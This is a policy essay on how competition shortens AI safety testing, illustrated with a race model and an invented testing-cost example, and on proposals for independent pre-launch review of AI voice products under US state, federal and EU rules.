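Anthropic once promised to pause developing and deploying a model if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the model reached the next level of danger. It replaced that policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, its main reason was that catastrophic risk depends on every leading developer. Anthropic argued that if it paused to build safeguards and the others did not, less responsible companies could take the lead. The company still ties some of its promises to what others do, in an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors" in the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from 8 July.

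Google took a similar position in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. It wrote that some safeguards have much less social value if only one company adopts them, and that its own use of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Google has since replaced that version, so its current rules may differ. The April 2026 version covers severe risks from highly capable models and leaves other risks to the company's wider safety practices.

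All three positions rest on the sound argument that a careful company may lose its influence over how the industry behaves if it falls far behind. But each company can make this argument about the others, and they may all end up with weaker safeguards than any of them wanted.

### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models this problem as a race between several teams to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will cause no disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus s wins.

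A team that wins without a disaster gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives every team 0. If another team wins safely, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity between teams on a scale from 0 to 1. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' skill, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap of Δ. The runner-up has two choices. It can let the leader win, which on average is worth (1 − e)s to it. Or it can reduce its own safety to just below s − Δ, win the race and get about s − Δ. It will accept second place only if

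(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses a safety level s = Δ/e, where Δ is the gap and e is enmity, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1. With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the gap doubles to 0.4, the chance of disaster falls to 20%. If the gap stays at 0.2 and enmity rises to 1, the chance rises to 80%.

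The main result is that teams can rationally take large risks that all of them would prefer to avoid. The danger grows when the leading teams are close together and when they care more about beating each other. Adding teams can make it worse. Unexpectedly, so does information about the teams' relative positions. A team that knows it is slightly behind can see that it would win by cutting safety, and the leader has to cut its own safety in response.

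Speech products don't meet several of the model's assumptions. Google, OpenAI and ByteDance all have customers for live voice, whereas the model assumes a single prize. A cloned voice used in a fraud harms the victim and perhaps the company that supplied the tool, whereas a disaster in the model ruins everyone. Companies also launch many products in succession, so losing customers' trust in one launch can hurt the next. The model gives a reason to expect less caution when rivals are close, but its percentages don't apply to a voice launch.

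Companies can see from public benchmarks how good their rivals' products are, which could intensify a race. Deutscher reported, for example, that Google's two September models took first and second place in an audio quality test by the start-up Hume AI. Publishing safety test results, by contrast, can reassure a company that its rivals are not cutting corners.

### The cost of another week

A company doesn't need to be in a race for a single prize to cut a review short. It only has to lose more from waiting than it expects to save. Suppose a firm is deciding how long to test a new voice product. All the numbers here are invented:

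- If it launches immediately, the expected harm to everyone is $40 million. Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its chance of happening, added up.
- Each week of testing removes a quarter of the harm that remains, so the first week removes $10 million and the second removes $7.5 million.
- The firm pays for 30% of any harm itself, through lawsuits, refunds and lost customers. Other people bear the rest.
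- Each week of delay costs the firm $2 million in revenue.

The first week of testing saves the firm 30% of $10 million, or $3 million, which is more than the $2 million it loses by waiting. The second week saves it $2.25 million. The third would save only about $1.7 million, so the firm launches after two weeks. If a rival is about to launch a similar product and the firm expects to lose $4 million for each week it waits, even the first week is no longer worthwhile, so the firm launches without further testing.

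| Share of the harm the firm pays for | Testing when a week costs $2 million | Harm remaining | Testing when a week costs $4 million | Harm remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2 weeks | $22.5 million | None | $40 million |
| 60% | 4 weeks | $12.7 million | 2 weeks | $22.5 million |
| 100% | 6 weeks | $7.1 million | 4 weeks | $12.7 million |

The rival shortens the review by two weeks in every row, but it does the most damage where the firm pays for the smallest share of the harm. Doubling that share from 30% to 60% exactly cancels the rival's effect, because the firm compares its own saving with its own loss. Governments that can't reduce competition could therefore restore those two weeks of testing by making firms pay for more of the harm they cause.

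Real firms don't know these numbers, and a week of testing won't always reduce harm so predictably. They may also lose customers permanently by launching second, which would make delay more expensive than the example suggests. But a firm can reduce the cost of waiting by releasing the safer part of its product first. OpenAI did this with Voice Engine in 2023, when it sold preset voices and withheld cloning.

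### When a slower launch pays

OpenAI's GPT‑Live did well even though Google and ByteDance already had live voice assistants when it launched. The Russian-language technology site The Geek reports that, according to OpenAI, use of ChatGPT's voice features nearly doubled after the launch. Nearly everyone who talks to ChatGPT has moved to the new mode, and OpenAI plans to switch off most functions of the older voice modes on 11 December 2026. GPT‑Live might have gained more users by launching earlier, but the wait didn't keep it out of the market.

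Launching early doesn't guarantee success either. The Humane AI Pin, a wearable assistant, failed after its maker had spent hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Liberal.gr. Minfin's *Голосовий ШІ* (2026), summarising a TechCrunch article, reports that investors have put billions into voice AI, but industry executives say it still hasn't had a breakthrough comparable to ChatGPT's. If customers are still waiting for a product that works well, a company may gain more by fixing its product's faults than by launching a month sooner.

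Business customers can strengthen that incentive. Shawn Wen, the chief technology officer of PolyAI, which makes voice agents for customer service, says callers will trust such agents more when they answer quickly and accurately. Alex Gay of Otter, a service that records and transcribes meetings, warns that one mistake in a transcript can spoil the summary and task list made from it and weaken users' trust. Both want companies to tell people when an AI is involved. They sell to businesses, so they have a commercial reason to recommend caution.

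When OpenAI released GPT‑Live‑1 to developers, it said it had focused on giving them more control over how their voice agents speak and act. A bank needs this control before it lets an agent answer its phones, because callers will blame the bank for what the agent says. But business customers like banks mostly want reliability, and they may care less about whether a lonely teenager becomes attached to ChatGPT, since that isn't their responsibility.

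Liability can also make a firm pay for more of the harm. A large award in one of the lawsuits over ChatGPT, for example, could make OpenAI more willing to delay a product. But the company can pass some costs to customers, as it does by excluding prompt-to-voice from its indemnity. In the invented example, that would be like reducing the firm's share from 60% to 30%, which would lead it to test for less time.

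OpenAI has accepted some costly delays in a very competitive market, so it does not always put speed first. In August 2026, it reported a two-week pause in one kind of training for its newest models, and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold while it checked its safeguards. In November, it said that its new safety requirements "slow the pace of model releases", and cited GPT‑6.1 Astra as a model it was holding back.

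These delays followed the break-in at Hugging Face, which had damaged OpenAI's reputation and drawn the attention of governments. The delays applied to models that can carry out long tasks by themselves, and OpenAI kept launching speech products that autumn, including GPT‑Live‑1.1. The public could easily see who was responsible for the break-in, whereas voice fraud is hard to trace to one company and emotional reliance is hard to see at all. Concern for its reputation therefore gives a company less reason to delay a launch over those two harms.

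## Who besides the developer could review a launch?

A developer has little financial reason to spend extra weeks looking for faults that mostly hurt other people. In the earlier invented example, a firm that paid for 30% of the harm stopped testing after two weeks, even though six weeks would have been worthwhile counting everyone's losses. A reviewer who gains nothing from the launch and has the power to delay it could require the other four weeks.

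The developer also chooses the tests, decides which results are good enough and publishes them itself, often on launch day. Even an honest company can mislead itself this way. An outside reviewer could have checked OpenAI's conclusion that the later persuasion tests of GPT‑4o were flawed. It could also have asked how many prompts GPT‑Live's lower score for emotional reliance was based on, and requested a larger test.

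Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, argued that the public can't expect industry to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. At a hearing reported by Citizen Portal, Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, a campaign group, compared AI audits to audits of financial statements. Investors want an auditor because they can't tell from outside which companies lie about their profits.

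Careful developers could also benefit from outside review. For example, OpenAI's rules require it to confirm what a rival has done before it relaxes a safeguard in response to the rival's release. A reviewer who had examined both companies could confirm this better than OpenAI could. If every developer had to wait for a review, none would lose customers to a competitor that skipped it.

Independence doesn't improve the tests, though. Even an independent reviewer will miss a speech model imitating its user's voice if they test only whether the model helps with biological weapons.

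### Who chooses the reviewer and what it can do

The table compares the main arrangements and proposals in late 2026.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the reviewer | What the reviewer can examine | Can anyone outside the company stop a launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK and US government institutes | The government | What the developer agrees to share | No |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer | Internal systems and staff, on agreed terms | No |
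| White House accord | The developer | Whether the company's controls work | No |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | The developer, if it wants a review | What the developer agrees to share | No |
| Illinois' SB 315 | The developer, which must hire one | All materials the audit needs | No |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The developer, though the European Commission can appoint its own experts | The model and the developer's risk assessment | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
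| California's November 2026 proposal | The state licenses reviewers and may assign them | The model, at every stage of development | The state could, in an emergency |
| Approval modelled on medicines | A regulator | The evidence the regulator demands | Yes, by refusing approval |

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) employ their own specialists, so the developer neither picks nor pays the testers. But the developer still decides whether to give them a model and how long before the launch. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine advanced models before release, apparently because of cybersecurity risks, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Developers can comply with a request even when no law requires it, as OpenAI did that month when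 it limited GPT‑5.6 to selected partners.

Embedded evaluators work inside the company. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting them, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. If they had the employee-like access that GovAI recommends, they could notice a hurried test while there was still time to extend it, which an evaluator who sees only the finished system card can't do. But the company decides whether to grant this access, and access alone doesn't let an evaluator delay a launch.

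On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee receive the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets no common method, so each company may choose a different evaluator and different tests. The accord is voluntary, though it "may make sense to codify these steps" later, according to its text as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

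### California and Illinois

On 9 September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which lets a state agency designate expert auditors as independent verification organisations. According to the legal text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an auditor may accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, but not a fee that depends on the result. Under section 8898.4, developers do not have to hire one of these auditors to develop or deploy a model.

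Newsom signed AB 1405 the same day, which covers anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law. Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work, and their reports must describe any deficiencies, the remedies and the limits of the audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell such audits. Newsom has ordered the agency to publish its criteria for designated reviewers by 1 May 2027 and to start registering auditors by December 2027.

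A developer might still pay for a voluntary audit, because SB 813 makes the audit relevant but not conclusive evidence if someone sues over harm from the model. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the original bill would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by a model that a designated private body had certified. That would have persuaded many developers to seek certification, but someone harmed by a fault the certifier had missed could have lost the right to compensation.

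An earlier version of SB 53, California's 2025 law on catastrophic AI risks, would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

In November 2026 a California state agency, advised by four outside experts, proposed making independent testing compulsory. Licensed reviewers would turn state standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state could order a shutdown with compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and the developer could challenge the order in court. The testing would cover training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The proposal isn't binding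 unless the legislature passes it, and members can't introduce bills until 7 December.

Illinois went further than California's existing laws when it enacted SB 315 in the summer of 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must hire an independent auditor every year if they earned more than $500 million the year before, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor must have access to all the materials it needs and must follow the developer's security rules (DLA Piper, 2026). The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the change as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work. A company could pass this audit by following its own safety framework, even if the framework didn't mention AI-generated voices.

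Other governments in the US are considering similar rules. DLA Piper reports that two members of Congress, one from each party, have drafted a bill to have the federal government license reviewers, and that Virginia has ordered a study of the idea. If the federal government adopts equivalent requirements, developers that meet them could also satisfy Illinois law, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

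### Europe and the medicines model

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission the strongest powers any public authority has over flagship models. Developers must test models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, and must reduce that risk. The Commission can evaluate such a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and under Article 93 it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These powers took effect in August 2026, so the Commission has had little time to use them.

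The code of practice that accompanies the Act, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Companies that sign it must normally have qualified outsiders evaluate a model with systemic risk. They can skip this step if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they have looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. They send the Commission a report on the model by the time they release it, but don't have to wait for the Commission's approval.

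Before selling a new drug, a company must show a regulator that it is safe and effective and get the regulator's approval. The drug typically goes first to a few dozen people, then to a few hundred, then to as many as several thousand. In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed applying lessons from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to large AI models. Developers would have to prove safety to a regulator at set points, and monitoring would continue after release.

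Drug trials resemble a staged rollout, except that someone outside the company decides when to move to the next stage. But a volunteer in a drug trial accepts a risk to their own body, whereas a customer who tries out voice cloning may put someone else's savings at risk. So even a small trial of voice cloning would need a check that the people whose voices are cloned have consented.

### A reviewed model gains voice cloning

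A developer could have its flagship model reviewed while it speaks in preset voices, then six months later let customers upload a recording and have the model converse in that person's voice. OpenAI did something close to this in September 2026, when it let approved customers use cloned voices with GPT‑Live. Its July system card had assessed a product with preset voices.

| Arrangement | Would the change trigger a review? | Are fraud and impersonation in scope? | Is emotional reliance in scope? |
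|---|---|---|---|
| UK and US institutes | Only if the developer offers the model | Fraud is within the UK institute's remit, while the US one concentrates on security | The UK institute has researched it |
| Embedded evaluators | They might see the change without a formal trigger | Depends on their terms | Depends on their terms |
| White House accord | It names no trigger | Not named | Not named |
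| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | Yes, if the developer pays for such a review | Yes, on the same condition |
| Illinois' SB 315 | A public report, if the model is "substantially modified" | Only at catastrophic scale | No |
| EU code of practice | An updated report, if the change undermines the earlier conclusion on risk | Mainly as large-scale manipulation | Not named |
| California's November proposal | Testing would continue at every stage | Only at catastrophic scale | No |
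| Approval modelled on medicines | Yes, if a new function counts as a new use | If the regulator includes them | If the regulator includes it |

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that a developer in Illinois must publish a report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the report must list the kinds of output the model supports, such as text or audio. Adding speech to a text model would change that list, but adding voice cloning to a model that already produced audio would not. The developer could argue that cloning was a minor change rather than a substantial modification, even though it could be very useful to impersonators. The annual audit might not help either, because if the developer launched cloning a month after one audit, the next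 could be eleven months away.

The EU code's trigger suits this case better because it depends on risk. A company must update its report if it has reason to think that a change in the model or its use has materially undermined its earlier conclusion that the risks were acceptable. If that conclusion relied on preset voices, a cloning function would clearly undermine it. But the developer makes this judgment first, and may not have considered voice fraud a systemic risk in the original report. The code names four such risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Article 50 of the Act requires developers to mark synthetic audio, including cloned voices, but it does not require a review.

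OpenAI's GPT‑5.4 Pro shows why it matters which changes trigger a review. In 2026 OpenAI published a system card for a text model, GPT‑5.4 Thinking, but critics pointed out that the card did not cover GPT‑5.4 Pro, a version that uses more computing power to work on an answer. OpenAI may well have tested Pro internally, but outside readers couldn't tell whether the extra computing power had moved the model closer to a danger threshold. If a company can treat a stronger version as the same model, it can do the same with a new voice function. OpenAI did publish a separate card for GPT‑Live, so its practice is not consistently lax, but customers can't count on a new card without a rule for which changes require one.

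Even a clear trigger won't help if the reviewer is looking for other dangers. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if an incident could kill at least 50 people, involve a chemical or biological weapon, or cause losses above $1 billion, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The $25 million deepfake fraud in Hong Kong would have to be more than 40 times as large to qualify. Americans reported losing nearly $3 billion to impostors in 2024, but those losses came from many separate frauds, and the definition applies to single incidents.

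California's November proposal also covers only catastrophic risk, leaving out threats to children's safety and mental health, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Its co-authors argue that a system of licensed auditors will make it easier to test for other harms later. That is plausible for the licences and the rules on access, which would work for any subject, but less so for the tests, since a specialist in cyberattacks won't necessarily know how to study loneliness.

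One California law, SB 1119, comes closer to addressing emotional reliance. Signed on 10 September 2026, it requires operators of companion chatbots to get independent child-safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. An ordinary assistant that starts to speak like a friend might count as a companion, but there would still be no equivalent audit for adults who come to rely on its voice.

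### Dessa, a speech model for safety researchers first

On 23 October 2026 Block, the payments company led by Jack Dorsey, introduced a full-duplex speech model called Dessa. Block says it trained Dessa entirely on recordings of human conversation, without text. The model laughs mid-sentence and can run on a high-end MacBook. Some of its makers came from a Toronto start-up, also named Dessa, that recreated the podcaster Joe Rogan's voice in 2019, according to Chaco Prensa's *La empresa de Jack Dorsey creó una inteligencia artificial de voz* (2026).

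Block is giving early access to a small group of AI safety researchers, who will look for unexpected risks before the company considers a wider release, according to Financial Express' *Why Jack Dorsey's new voice AI is taking over social feeds*. Block also presents the model as safety research, arguing that a voice assistant that can't hear that someone is in serious pain will carry on as if nothing were wrong. That danger is real, but a model that can hear distress could also exploit it.

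This order of release is sensible because outsiders can find faults before anyone depends on the product. But Block decides who gets access. The Indian Express' *Jack Dorsey’s Block unveils new voice AI model* reported that the company had not published any evaluation. The News International's *Block’s Dessa AI voice model learned to talk without text* reported that every early demonstration came from Block. The review's independence will depend on whether the researchers may publish bad results and whether Block waits for their findings.

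Dessa's design also makes some checks harder because the model produces no written reply that a filter could read first. The developer would have to transcribe or analyse the sound instead. Prism, a voice model that the start-up Rime launched five days later, drafts each call-centre reply as text so that compliance rules can screen every word before the model speaks, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*.

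State laws on advanced models almost certainly don't cover Dessa. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Block trained Dessa on a single Nvidia GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 processors. At about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, a typical speed for training at full use, the rack would take more than 17 years to reach that threshold. The computing power used in training is a reasonable guide to whether a model can help design a weapon, but a poor guide to whether it can imitate a relative's voice, because many voice-cloning tools are small models.

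### Objections to outside review

The most obvious drawback of outside review is delay. The FDA normally aims to decide on a standard new-drug application within about ten months. OpenAI replaced GPT‑Live with GPT‑Live‑1.1 after about three, so a review on the FDA's timetable would have taken longer than the product lasted. A patient who is losing her speech can't easily wait that long either. Supporters of review reply that an evaluator can start before the developer finishes and need only examine what has changed. SB 813 helps by directing the agency to accept earlier audits that meet substantially similar requirements. A review of a few weeks is therefore realistic for a voice function, though not for a completely new kind of model.

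Companies also worry about leaks. An outside tester might expose trade secrets or lose control of model files that nobody could recall. Illinois makes auditors follow the developer's security protocols, and SB 813 lists cybersecurity lapses among the grounds for suspending a reviewer. Testing on the developer's own servers would reduce the risk further. But a developer can also use secrecy to withhold what reviewers need. METR reported getting only "limited access" for a 2024 evaluation, according to Jackson (2025) in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say*.

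The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature. Its representative told legislators that AI auditing lacked objective standards, and that a registry without them would produce questionable audits and breed distrust, Citizen Portal reported. This criticism is fair for audits of new and poorly understood risks, but less convincing for voice cloning. Consumer Reports tested consent checks by trying to get past them with public recordings, which doesn't require scarce experts. Emotional reliance is harder to assess because reviewers would need psychologists and several months of data. The shortage of experts may also ease as demand grows. A policy analyst told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

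Reviewers who depend on developers may be reluctant to criticise them. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Rif Saurous, who works for METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so they can keep working with them, CalMatters reported. SB 813's ban on fees that depend on the result doesn't remove this pressure. A reviewer that charges $1 million per launch would keep that fee after a harsh report, but could lose $5 million if it had hoped for five more such contracts from the same company. If the state assigned reviewers, as California's November proposal suggests, a developer unhappy with a report couldn't switch to another reviewer.

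Rules that are easy for a large company to follow can ruin a small one, so Illinois requires annual audits only for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. That threshold also exempts specialist suppliers of voice cloning, whose products may be easier to misuse. According to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, a 2025 report commissioned by Newsom suggested that thresholds also consider what a model can do and how many people use it. A small company with a popular cloning tool would then need a review, while one with a few hundred users might not. Neither approach covers files that people have already downloaded.

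### What a proportionate review could contain

Existing laws and proposals contain most of what a review of a new voice, image or video function would need. The developer could be required to update its public report whenever it adds a form of output, as the Illinois report's list of outputs suggests. The EU code's test would cover changes the list misses, such as the move from preset to cloned voices. An evaluator embedded in the company could check that the developer didn't describe a major change as minor.

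The review would then examine only what changed and reuse earlier work on the rest, as SB 813 allows. A state-licensed reviewer, preferably one the state assigned, would get enough access to test the function together with its safeguards. Under the November proposal, reviewers would turn state standards into test procedures. For voice cloning, those standards would have to cover fraud and impersonation. If children could use the product as a companion, the reviewer could add a child-safety audit like the one in SB 1119.

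AB 1405 has a good outline for the reviewer's report: what the audit covered, what it found, what the developer did about each deficiency and what remained untested. The public version could appear before or at launch, as Illinois requires for the developer's own report, and the regulator could receive the unredacted findings. After launch, the developer would report serious incidents quickly. The November proposal would cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, but it would be useful here only if its definition of a critical incident included serious cases of voice fraud.

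The proposals differ most on what should happen if the reviewer objects and the developer wants to launch anyway. The White House accord would send the dispute to a committee of the company's own board, while the medicines model would make the developer wait. A proportionate rule could use both, depending on how easily the company can reverse the next step. A board committee may be enough for a trial with a thousand customers on the company's servers, provided the regulator sees the objection. The case for requiring approval is much stronger when a developer wants to publish the weights of a voice-cloning model, because the developer can't take them back if the reviewer turns out to be right.
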